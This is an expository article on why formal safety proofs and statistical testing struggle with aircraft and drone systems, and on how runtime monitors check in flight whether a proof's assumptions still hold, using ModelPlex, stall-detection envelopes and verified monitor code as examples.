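Most safety proofs answer whether a system can get from its starting states to an unsafe one, which is called a reachability question. The question is decidable for a class of models if a single algorithm can answer it correctly in finite time for every model in the class. A hybrid automaton models a system as a set of modes, such as climbing and level flight, with rules for how each variable changes within a mode and when the system may switch to another. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) identified the boundary between decidable and undecidable classes of these automata.

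Their positive result concerns rectangular automata, in which each variable changes at a rate between fixed limits. In their example, the water level in a tank falls 2 to 4 centimetres a second when a valve is in one position and rises 1 to 3 in the other. Reachability is decidable for these automata under two restrictions. The model may not compare two variables that have different rate limits, and it must give a variable a fresh value whenever that variable's limits change. Removing either restriction makes the problem undecidable.

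Even a crude model of an aircraft can break the rule about fresh values. When the aircraft levels off after a climb, the limits on its vertical speed change, but its height continues from its current value. Henzinger and colleagues also showed that adding a single stopwatch to a model whose other variables are all ordinary clocks makes reachability undecidable. A stopwatch can pause and resume, like a counter for the total time spent in icing conditions. A model with one can imitate any computer program, so an algorithm for reachability could also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

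Other small changes to a model can also make reachability undecidable. According to *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999), reachability in a model with only clocks is decidable if the coefficients in its switching conditions are rational, but undecidable if they come from the set {1, √2}.

Mitra concludes in *Reachability analysis* that safety properties cannot be verified automatically for an undecidable class of models. No program can succeed on every model in the class, but engineers can still prove particular models safe. Cleaveland and colleagues did so for ACAS X, using hybrid games far more general than rectangular automata.

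The result of a safety check also depends on how much numerical error it allows. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) limits the duration, the number of mode switches and the range of each variable, and accepts a small numerical error, δ. Its algorithm returns either "safe", which is exact within those limits, or "δ-unsafe", which means that some change of at most δ to the numbers in the model would make it reach an unsafe state. Suppose two aircraft must stay 150 metres apart and δ amounts to 1 metre. If they pass at 150.5 metres in the model, the algorithm may return "δ-unsafe" even though they meet the requirement.

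Gao and colleagues argue that engineers should treat a system as unsafe if a slight disturbance could make it unsafe, since such disturbances are unavoidable in the physical world. With this tolerance, whether a system can become unsafe within a bounded time is decidable for almost all the equations that occur in realistic hybrid systems, although the exact problem is undecidable even for simple classes of hybrid automata. A proof about the next 40 seconds of a landing is therefore more likely to fail because the computation takes too long than because the problem is undecidable.

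### Calculations that take too long

One common way to calculate reachability is to divide the range of each variable into points and examine every combination. With 100 points per variable, a model with d variables has a grid of 100^d combinations, or cells. The table shows how long one pass over the grid takes at a billion cells a second. A full calculation needs many passes.

| Variables | What they could describe | Cells | Time for one pass |
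|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | An aircraft's position | 10⁶ | A thousandth of a second |
| 6 | Position and velocity | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 9 | Position, velocity and attitude | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| 12 | All of these and the rates of rotation | 10²⁴ | 32 million years |

Describing the motion of a rigid aircraft that can move and turn freely takes at least twelve variables, before anyone adds wind, sensors or other traffic. On a grid with 100 divisions per variable, a calculation that now takes 17 minutes for six variables would take 32 million years for twelve. A computer a thousand times faster would still need 32,000 years, and in 17 minutes it could handle seven variables but not eight. A coarser grid reduces the work. The ACAS X table has 29 million regions in five dimensions, equivalent to about 31 divisions per dimension. But a coarse grid can miss a narrow danger between its points unless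 the calculation adds a margin to allow for it.

Neural networks are hard to verify for a related reason. Verifying one means determining whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits, such as a turn towards the intruder. "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" claims that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody has found an algorithm that solves any of them quickly in every case.

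Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found gaps in its proof. The original proof used an input to the network as the solution to check, but inputs are real numbers, and the proof put no limit on how many digits they might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU neurons receive a positive input. Given such a list, a computer can solve the resulting linear equations and inequalities in polynomial time. The hard part is finding the right list among the 2^k possible lists for k neurons.

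To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, the proof builds a network that represents a logical formula, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The network must somehow exclude all the numbers in between, and the component originally meant to do this let some of them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which equals zero only when x is 0 or 1. An input of 0.3, for example, gives −0.3. They went on to prove that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and one output, so a simpler network structure does not remove the difficulty. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however, the running time grows only polynomially with the rest of the network.

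NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it does not predict how long a tool will take on a particular network. Reluplex, for example, was practical for the ACAS Xu networks. An engineer usually learns whether a network is tractable by running the tool on it.

### Bounds too loose to use

The larger, simpler sets that tools use in reachability analysis can also defeat a proof, because the added margin can accumulate.

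Suppose a tool calculates where the landing aircraft could be, one second at a time. The sideways error starts at 0.5 metres and the real controller steadily reduces it. At each step, however, the tool encloses the possible positions in a slightly larger box, so that the calculated error grows by 10%. After k seconds it is

0.5 × 1.1^k metres

The calculated error passes the 5-metre limit at 25 seconds, so the tool cannot prove the landing property over a 40-second approach. It has not found an unsafe landing either, so it should report "unknown". If a better choice of shape reduces the error's growth to 5% a second, the error after 40 seconds is 3.5 metres and the proof succeeds.

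A cautious assumption can have the same effect without any error in the calculation. If another aircraft may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared in any direction, it could be 50 metres from its predicted position after 10 seconds and 1,800 metres away after a minute. In busy airspace, the region it could reach would soon cover every route the protected aircraft could take. More accurate calculation can't shrink this region, because the assumption allows the other aircraft to reach all of it. Engineers could instead assume that the other aircraft will follow its flight plan, but the proof would no longer apply if it left that plan.

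Probability bounds can also become vacuous, meaning that they are true but rule nothing out. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of the 400 camera images in the final 40 seconds of the approach has a 2% chance of violating a perception contract, that sum is 8, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. To bound the risk of any violation at 1% by this method, engineers would need a probability of at most 1 in 40,000 per image.

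In some systems, the worst case has no limit. Paul and colleagues model aircraft that must agree on which newcomer to admit. Their model puts no upper limit on message delay, so an aircraft waiting for a reply cannot tell a slow message from a failed aircraft. They cite a result by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which implies that no protocol can guarantee that the aircraft will choose a leader in such a network. Paul and colleagues' proof of eventual agreement gives no time limit, and for any deadline, the model permits a longer delay. Planners can therefore only calculate the probability of meeting a deadline, and to do that they need a model of how delays vary.

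### Surroundings that nobody can fully describe

Engineers often have no formula for the inputs they want a proof to cover, as with the landing camera. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, identifies this as a general weakness of formal verification. Formal verification scales badly, and it often cannot handle "semantic" properties, which concern what an input means, because they rarely have a mathematical form.

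Verification tools usually check how a network handles small changes to a known picture, for example every version in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. But according to the workshop report, real disturbances come from rain, fog or alterations to the scene. A raindrop on the lens changes a few pixels by a large amount, and fog changes almost all of them together. Engineers could increase ε until it allowed for both, but an ε of half the brightness range would also allow every picture to become plain grey. No network can find a runway in a plain grey picture, so every network would fail the check.

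Other traffic poses a similar problem. Engineers can use an aircraft's physical limits to bound how it can move, but they have no equation for what its pilot will decide. They can describe weather with equations, but lack the fine-scale measurements needed to initialise them, since a gust that matters to a small drone may be only a few metres across.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment. Other engineers also work from imperfect models, but they can allow for the errors by adding margin. A beam that holds 20 tonnes in a test will also hold 10, so a designer can make it stronger than the model requires. Passing a harder test does not give the same assurance for software, because software failures come from particular combinations of events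 and an easier input is not necessarily safer. The ACAS Xu prototype reversed a turn as an angle passed from −180 to 180 degrees, although the encounter had become no more demanding.

Proofs can also contain errors. Littlewood and Strigini expect better tools to greatly reduce such errors, but see no similar remedy for a mismatch between the model and reality.

### How much testing a very low failure rate needs

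A flight test does not need a complete model, because the air and the traffic are real. But it can only support a claim in proportion to its length. Suppose a system fails at a constant, unknown rate of λ per hour. The probability that it completes n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). As with the 300 test approaches, the 95% upper bound is the rate that would give a failure-free test only a 5% chance:

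e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

A thousand failure-free hours support a claim of no more than 3 failures per 1,000 hours. The target for catastrophic failures of large transport aircraft is one per billion flight hours, which would take about 3 billion failure-free hours to support. Flying day and night, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years to complete the test, and 1,000 aircraft would need about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

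Butler and Finelli came to a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA in the early 1990s. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies under test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

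Littlewood and Strigini describe the same limit in terms of belief. An observer starts with no information about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that the system will also survive the next t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 50%. An observer who wants even odds of surviving a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must have believed in nearly those odds before the test began.

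However, the one-in-a-billion target is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each of an aircraft's many critical systems adds to the risk.

Authorities have nevertheless approved aircraft without statistical evidence at this level. *Design for validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics acknowledged limits to what it could verify about the software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that people used their argument to defend this practice, reasoning that the standard was right to rely on good development methods because nobody could demonstrate the number. The two researchers disagree and want authorities to state how much confidence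 the methods justify, even if the answer is uncomfortable. Other standards do include statistical tests. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Ways around the limits

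Engineers can sometimes avoid a large calculation by decomposing the model into smaller ones. Splitting a twelve-variable model into four groups of three, for example, shrinks the grid from 10²⁴ cells to 4 million. Engineers must then treat each group's influence on the others as a disturbance within fixed limits. This works well when the groups interact weakly, but strong interactions require wide limits, which may make the resulting bounds too loose to be useful.

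Decomposition can also reduce testing. Suppose a learned controller leaves its safe corridor once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor and recovery function fail to correct one in 100,000 of these departures. The combined failure rate is one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, engineers could support the two figures separately with 30,000 failure-free flight hours and 300,000 successful recoveries, which is difficult but imaginable. However, the recoveries must start from situations that the controller actually gets into. If low sun confuses the controller's camera and the monitor uses the same camera, tests in good light will greatly overstate the monitor's success.

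Butler and Finelli analyse software that runs in three separately written versions and takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and runs once a second, independent failures would give a system failure rate of about one in 100 million per hour. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be as high as 1% per hour. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to intrinsically difficult inputs, so that separate teams get the same ones wrong. Engineers would need billions of hours of testing to rule out rare shared failures directly.

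Abstraction replaces a detailed model with a simpler one that includes all of its behaviour. A perception contract, for example, needs only a few variables instead of thousands of pixels, but it permits combinations of errors that the camera would never produce.

Simulation can produce the necessary hours much faster than flight. A thousand computers, each running at a thousand times real speed, would simulate 3 billion hours in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but point out that the remaining doubt is then about the simulator and the program that judges each result. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that their simulator omits a condition that causes one failure per 100,000 hours. That possibility alone adds an expected failure rate of one per 10 million hours, a hundred times the one-in-a-billion target, however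 long the simulation runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by making dangerous conditions more common and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose gusts above 20 metres per second occur on one approach in 100,000, and 1% of those approaches fail. In ordinary simulation, engineers would see such a failure about once in 10 million runs. If they put strong gusts in half of 20,000 runs, they would see about 100 failures. Strong gusts are 50,000 times more common in these runs than in reality, so each failure counts as 1/50,000. The estimate is

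100 × (1/50,000) / 20,000 = 1 in 10 million

The method works for dangers that engineers already know about. Even if the other 10,000 runs, in ordinary gusts, contain no failures, the 3/n rule only shows that the failure rate there is below about 3 in 10,000. The estimate also depends on the assumed frequency of strong gusts. If strong gusts are ten times as common as assumed, the risk from them is ten times the estimate.

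Prior evidence, such as a developer's record on earlier projects, can also reduce the testing required. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the chance of failure on the next use is still 4.5%. Combining evidence about the method with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either does alone, but in their analysis not dramatically more.

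Data from debugging do not help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program whose failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six repairs. By that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the reliability required for a 10-hour flight, and finding the last fault would take 340,000 years at normal speed. About 1.3 years of testing is enough for a program that receives one input a day, if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. Flight controls need ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves them no time.

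A more promising use of prior evidence is to estimate the probability that a simple program has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini see advantages in this for systems that combine two different channels. Suppose a complex function fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers judge that its simple backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most 1 in 10 million. This holds even if the same inputs are difficult for both channels, because a backup without faults handles those inputs correctly. The weakest part of the argument is the 1 in 1,000 estimate, which must allow for errors in the specification as well as in the code.

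Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worries that manufacturers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk where a reliability estimate is available. His argument is compatible with Butler and Finelli's result, which concerns extremely low failure rates in real-time systems.

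### Whether there is a single threshold

What engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, on the evidence they can collect and on what is already known about similar systems, so there is no single level of complexity beyond which proof stops being useful. Littlewood and Strigini complain that readers have wrongly credited them with a fixed limit of around one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They consider it absurd to apply the same limit to a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code and to a national air traffic control system.

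The limits of proof move in the same way, depending on the property, the abstraction and the available computing power. In the landing example, the tool whose calculated error grew by 10% a second failed over 40 seconds, but over 20 seconds its error is 3.4 metres and the proof succeeds. A different shape for the calculated set can extend the proof to 40 seconds, and a faster computer can divide the set into smaller pieces that grow less. Leaving out the aircraft's attitude makes the grid manageable, but the model can then no longer show whether a wingtip touches the runway. Adding another aircraft with six variables makes proof harder because it multiplies the size of the grid by 10¹².

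More computing power does not make up for the lack of a complete description. Engineers need photographs to learn how a particular runway looks in fog, for example, and however many they collect, they cannot be sure the collection is complete. They can narrow this gap with measurements, and they can choose properties that depend less on what is missing.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

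AI safety researchers also disagree about how much this gap matters. Some have proposed that machines come with mathematical proofs that they cannot cause certain kinds of physical harm, and drones are a standard example. Sceptics reply that mathematics can only prove statements about symbols, and that no complex machine in use today has a proof of what it will do in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally checked its software for internal errors, but they did not prove that the parachute would open or that the atmosphere would behave as expected.

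The sceptics also object that a detailed prediction needs detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are often harder to obtain than the equations. They add that users have no simple way to confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A proof about an aircraft as designed does not cover one with ice on its wings or a wrongly connected sensor. Faster automated theorem proving would help little with either problem.

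Critics of this argument say that it disputes a much broader claim than many of the proposals make. To prove that a drone will never hurt anyone, engineers would need a model of people, buildings and weather. They would need far less to prove that it stays inside a boundary whenever its position error is below 3 metres and the wind is below 15 metres per second. That narrower property is useful, and existing methods can prove properties of this kind.

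A proof does not need a model of everything, as the critics say, but the narrower claim still depends on two physical conditions that mathematics cannot establish. The sceptics accept that engineers may obtain guarantees about approximate models over short periods, and that an aircraft could calculate some of these on board. The two sides are therefore closer on local guarantees than on the broad claim. A guarantee for the drone near its boundary depends largely on whether it can check during the flight that its position error and the wind are still within their limits.

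## Checking in flight whether a proof still applies

A drone with a wind sensor can check directly whether the wind is within the limit its proof assumes. The proof also assumes that the drone moves as the model predicts. No single measurement can confirm this, so the onboard computer has to compare the drone's motion with what the model allows.

### Comparing the aircraft's motion with the model

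Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, showed how to derive this comparison from the verified model. Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow, but a drone that must stay below 120 metres has the same structure. In a simplified model, the drone climbs at exactly the rate its computer chooses, and the computer makes a new choice at least every 2 seconds. If h is the height in metres and v is the climb rate in metres per second, the computer must obey

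v ≤ (120 − h) / 2

In the model, a drone that starts below 120 metres and follows this rule can't exceed the limit before its next choice. The same argument applies to every later choice, so the drone never exceeds the limit.

During the flight, a runtime monitor takes two successive heights, h₀ and h₁, measured t seconds apart. The model permits the change if

v ≤ (120 − h₀) / 2, h₁ = h₀ + vt and 0 ≤ t ≤ 2

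These conditions apply to the computer's choice, the drone's motion and the timing. If they all hold, the model contains a path from the earlier state to the later one. The proof covers every such path, so the later state is safe if the earlier one met the proof's starting conditions. The next comparison starts from the later state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to self-driving cars, describes the later state as inheriting the safety proof.

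Suppose the drone is at 110 metres and chooses to climb at 4 metres per second, which is within its limit of 5. After 1.5 seconds it should be at 116 metres, but the altimeter reads 117.5, perhaps because of a 1-metre-per-second updraught. The drone is still below 120 metres, so it has not violated the property. However, the model does not include updraughts, so the proof no longer applies to what happens next. At 117.5 metres, the rule still allows a climb of 1.25 metres per second. With the updraught, that would take the drone to 122 metres in 2 seconds.

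The monitor can raise an alarm even when the model is right. Searching the model in flight for a path that matches the observed change would take too long, so Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover beforehand to reduce the search to a simple arithmetic condition. If the condition holds, such a path exists. But the condition may be stricter than necessary, and the monitor then rejects some changes that the model permits.

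A simpler monitor would just check whether the drone is below 120 metres, but it would give its first warning when the drone had already broken the limit. Mitsch and Platzer instead use three monitors:

- The model monitor compares successive measurements, as in the example.
- The controller monitor checks each choice before the aircraft carries it out, and replaces a forbidden choice with a verified one.
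- The prediction monitor checks whether a choice would remain safe if the motion differed from the model by a limited amount.

To allow for updraughts of up to 1 metre per second, the prediction monitor would have to check that h + 2(v + 1) ≤ 120. At 110 metres, the highest climb rate that meets this condition is 4 metres per second. The drone chose that rate, which is why the updraught did not take it past the limit. At 117.5 metres, the highest climb rate allowed is only 0.25 metres per second.

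The limit on updraughts is another assumption. Mitsch and Platzer accept that no guarantee is possible if there is no limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. The monitor could then detect deviations only when a measurement is taken, and the drone could rise above 120 metres and come back down between measurements.

Real altimeters are also noisy, so the measured height would almost never equal h₀ + vt exactly, and engineers have to allow some tolerance. If the tolerance is too narrow, the monitor will raise frequent false alarms, and if it is too wide, the monitor may miss a steady updraught. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that engineers should revise the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the approach to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state.

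### A correctness envelope for stall detection

Some proofs rely on statistical assumptions, which a monitor cannot check by comparing two states. Paul and colleagues give the example of a communication protocol that finishes within 8 milliseconds with 98% probability if message delays follow an exponential distribution with a particular rate. If the measured delays stop following that distribution, the proof no longer guarantees the 98% probability. Paul and colleagues call the set of conditions in which such a proof applies a correctness envelope.

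Their most developed example concerns stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*, by Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues, describes it in detail. The data came from 266 wind tunnel experiments on a wing 0.86 metres long with piezoelectric sensors, which produce a voltage when the wing vibrates. Each experiment used a fixed combination of airspeed and angle to the airflow, called a flight state.

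They divided the recordings into one-second windows and calculated each window's signal energy, the sum of its squared voltages. Within a flight state, the energies followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, so a mean μ and a standard deviation σ were enough to describe them. They used computer simulations of the airflow to determine which states were stalls, and measurements of the forces on the wing were consistent with the results.

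In flight, the monitor applies two tests to each new reading x. The z-predictability test asks whether the reading resembles any known flight state. It passes if, for at least one state,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) < z

The left-hand side is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single sensor it is |x − μ| / σ, the number of standard deviations between the reading and the mean. For several sensors, x and μ are lists of values, and the matrix Σ records how the sensors vary together, so the test can reject an unusual combination of readings even if each one is ordinary by itself.

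The τ-confidence test asks whether the reading clearly indicates stall or no stall. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(stall | x) = [Σ f(x) p over the stalled states] / [Σ f(x) p over all states]

Here Σ means a sum, f(x) is the height of a state's bell curve at x, and p is that state's probability before the reading. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues give every state the same p. The monitor reports "stall" if the result is at least τ, "no stall" if one minus the result is at least τ, and "uncertain" otherwise. The correctness envelope is the set of readings that pass both tests.

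As an illustration, suppose there are only two flight states. Signal energy has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in normal flight, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in a stall. A reading of 2.4 is 0.8 standard deviations from the normal mean. Apart from a constant that cancels out, the heights of the two curves at 2.4 are 1.45 for normal flight and 0.28 for stall. The probability of normal flight is therefore

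1.45 / (1.45 + 0.28) ≈ 84%

The table compares two settings that Cruz-Camacho and colleagues used for the real wing, applied here to the invented states.

| Reading | Distance from the nearest state | More probable condition | z = 1, τ = 80% | z = 2, τ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.8 | No stall, 84% | Inside, "no stall" | Outside, too uncertain |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | Stall, over 99.9% | Inside, "stall" | Inside, "stall" |
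| 5.5 | 1.5 | Stall, over 99.9% | Outside, too far from any state | Inside, "stall" |
| 8.0 | 4.0 | Stall, over 99.9% | Outside, too far from any state | Outside, too far from any state |

The reading of 8.0 shows why the monitor needs both tests. Bayes' rule gives a stall a probability close to 1, but only because the calculation includes just two states. A loose sensor could also produce such a reading, which the distance test rejects.

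Each setting is stricter than the other in one respect. With z = 1, a state's interval contains only about 68% of its own readings, compared with 95% for z = 2, so the monitor will often reject good data. But with τ = 80%, it accepts a classification with up to a 20% chance of being wrong according to the model, compared with 1% for τ = 99%.

The researchers have changed their advice on the settings. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues advise against a z above 3 or a τ below 65%, and prefer the smallest z that still performs well. An earlier paper, *Towards Provably Correct Probabilistic Flight Systems*, suggested a z between 2 and 6 and a τ of about 95% or more, which would exclude the z = 1, τ = 80% setting.

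### How well the stall envelope works

The results depend heavily on whether the monitor has the airspeed. A signal energy of about 1 probably means a stall at 6 metres per second but normal flight at 20. When Cruz-Camacho and colleagues combined all the airspeeds, with z = 2 and τ = 99%, the envelope excluded every reading between about 1 and 12.

The next table gives the shares of readings that the monitor is expected to classify correctly and wrongly. The remaining readings lie outside the envelope. The researchers used different values of z and τ for one and two sensors, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

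| Airspeeds in the model | One sensor, correct | One sensor, wrong | Two sensors, correct | Two sensors, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 metres per second | 99.4% | 0.13% | 99.6% | 0.01% |
| 20 metres per second | 92.9% | 0.88% | 91.8% | 0.05% |
| All | 70.2% | 3.3% | 79.0% | 0.99% |

Paul and colleagues present the wing sensors as a way to detect stalls without the usual airspeed and angle sensors. These figures only partly support that claim. A single wing sensor leaves more than a quarter of readings unclassified when the airspeed is unknown, and if the airspeed is wrong, the monitor could use the wrong model and mistake a stall for normal flight.

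The percentages are also predictions from the fitted bell curves, and Cruz-Camacho and colleagues did not measure them on new flights. The predictions are accurate only if the curves describe the wing in flight as well as they describe it in a low-turbulence wind tunnel.

The equal starting probabilities are another weakness. In the two-state illustration, a reading of 3.5 gives a 98% probability of stall. If the aircraft actually spends only 1% of its time in a stall, the correct probability is 29%. A monitor with τ set to 80% would report a stall, and most reports at that reading would be false. Designers can choose other starting probabilities, but they would need to know how often each state occurs in flight.

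An aircraft will also fly at angles between those tested, so Cruz-Camacho and colleagues used Gaussian process regression, a statistical interpolation method, to generate 100 more bell curves. At 14 metres per second, with z = 0.3 and τ = 90%, this increased the share of readings inside the envelope from 65.5% to 81.5%. The share classified wrongly also rose, from 0.2% to 0.49%. Both increases assume that the generated curves match what a wind tunnel would have measured.

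An aircraft that leaves one envelope may still be inside another. Paul and colleagues suggest parameterised proofs, in which engineers leave quantities such as a mean delay as variables for the aircraft to fill in during flight. In their example, message delays follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 5 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 1, so a message arrives within 10 milliseconds with 99.99997% probability. When the measured standard deviation rises to about 3.1, that probability falls to 94.4%, so the system extends the limit to 15 milliseconds, which gives 99.9%. This works only while the delays remain Gaussian, and the system has no guarantee if it changes to a model for which nobody has prepared a proof.

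### Combining several uncertain assumptions

A proof usually needs several assumptions to hold at once, and a monitor may not be able to determine with certainty whether each one does. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to combine these uncertainties. Engineers write a logical formula stating which assumptions are sufficient for the proof. For each assumption, they build a calibrated monitor that outputs the probability that the assumption holds. They then choose a function that combines the probabilities according to the formula.

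Suppose the landing proof requires the camera's position error to be below 3 metres (A₁) and the gusts to be weaker than 8 metres per second (A₂). If both assumptions hold, the aircraft satisfies the property, so

P(property) ≥ P(A₁ and A₂)

If the monitors output 95% for A₁ and 90% for A₂ and the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Without independence, it can be from 85% to 90%. The lower limit applies if the two assumptions never fail together, because their failure probabilities of 5% and 10% then add up to 15%. The upper limit applies if A₁ fails only when A₂ does, for example because strong gusts also shake the camera.

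The range becomes much wider with more assumptions. If ten assumptions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% if they are independent, but it could be anything from 50% to 95% if they may be dependent. A monitor that always multiplies the probabilities can therefore be too cautious if one cause, such as a storm, tends to break many assumptions together.

Dependence has the opposite effect when the proof needs only one of two assumptions to hold. Suppose it requires either the camera or a satellite receiver to be accurate, and the camera is accurate 95% of the time and the receiver 90%. If they fail independently, at least one is accurate 99.5% of the time. If the camera fails only when the receiver also fails, this drops to 95%, and the risk that neither is accurate is ten times as high.

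Even the lower limit of 85% in the landing example depends on how well the monitors are calibrated. A camera monitor's output of 95% may be right on average but too high in gusts. If the true figure in gusts is 68% and A₂ then has a 90% probability, the lower limit for both holding is 58%, not 85%. Calibrating each monitor separately is therefore not enough to make the combined probability reliable.

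Ruchkin and colleagues derived theoretical limits on the calibration error and conservatism of the combined monitor, and tested the method on an underwater vehicle and on a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. In both cases, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations. Neither case involved an aircraft, so the results are only indirect evidence for flight. As with ModelPlex, a low output does not mean that the aircraft is unsafe, because the aircraft may satisfy the property even when an assumption fails.

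### The monitor as software

An error in a runtime monitor could hide a dangerous condition. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of making sure a monitor is correct into validation, which checks whether its specification expresses what the engineers intended, and verification, which checks whether the code follows that specification.

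Many specifications use temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, use a monitoring system called R2U2 to supervise a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway by camera. R2U2 typically checks its formulas once or ten times a second. He and colleagues want an alarm if a large heading error e lasts for more than 10 seconds, and print the formula

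□((|e| > 10°) U[0 s, 9 s] (|e| ≤ 8°))

The box means "at all times" and U means "until". Under the usual definition of "until", the error must stay above 10 degrees until it falls to 8 or less, which must happen within 9 seconds. An error of 9 degrees satisfies neither condition, so the printed formula would trigger an alarm immediately. A formula closer to the stated intention would require that whenever the error exceeds 10 degrees, it falls to 8 or less within 9 seconds. A program that correctly implements the printed formula would reproduce this mistake.

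An R2U2 formula also has a weaker connection to a proof than a ModelPlex monitor does. Engineers write the formula themselves, with help from statistical analysis of the system. If the formula holds, the aircraft has met that one condition, but this does not show that any safety proof applies.

NASA uses Copilot, a language for writing monitors, on experimental drones and rovers. Copilot treats each sensor as a stream of values, and its compiler translates the monitor's specification into C, which is common in embedded software. The generated program uses a fixed amount of memory. When a condition in the specification becomes true, the program calls a function that other engineers supply, for example to raise an alarm.

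Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier to check each translation. It represents the specification and the C program as two sequences of states, and uses a method called bisimulation to prove that if the two match before a step, they also match after it. If they match at the start, they therefore match at every later step. The resulting theorem is that both call the same functions with the same values, and either cannot crash or crash on exactly the same inputs.

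The tool found several errors in Copilot's compiler. In one, a function that gives the sign of a number returned 0 for an input of zero in the specification but 1 in the C program. Scott and colleagues also found unsafe uses of memory, and Copilot's developers have fixed all the reported errors. The project took just under a year, much less than earlier efforts to verify entire compilers, because the team checked each generated program separately instead of proving the compiler correct for every possible program. The analysis works on an intermediate form of the C program, so it does not cover the final translation into machine instructions.

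Correct code can still give a late warning. In one of their examples, a thermostat turns on the heating if the average of the last five temperatures falls below 18°C. If the temperature drops from 20°C to 15°C, the average takes three steps to fall below the limit. This delay is harmless in a thermostat, but a similar average of airspeeds, checked once a second, would delay a warning by 3 seconds. Either program would pass CopilotVerifier, since the delay is part of the specification.

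For the stall envelope, Cruz-Camacho and colleagues used the proof assistant Agda to prove that a reading is inside the envelope exactly when it passes both tests, and generated a monitor from the same definitions. The proofs cover the mathematics of the envelope and cannot show that the wing's readings are Gaussian. The monitor the researchers describe checks only z-predictability and uses rounded arithmetic, whereas the proofs use exact numbers.

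*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of the same name that comes closest to an unbroken chain from proof to running program. The system uses three separate proof tools to produce verified controllers and monitors from a verified model. The model may still not describe the physical surroundings faithfully, so the monitors check this during operation. Bohrer and colleagues tested the controllers and monitors on ordinary commercial robots.

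### Assumptions that no monitor checks

A monitor can only compare measurements, and a faulty measurement may still fit the model. Suppose the altimeter on the drone with the 120-metre limit always reads 3 metres too low. The change between any two readings is correct, so the drone appears to move as the model predicts. All three ModelPlex monitors could accept a flight at 122 metres, because the altimeter reads 119. Only an independent height measurement would reveal the error.

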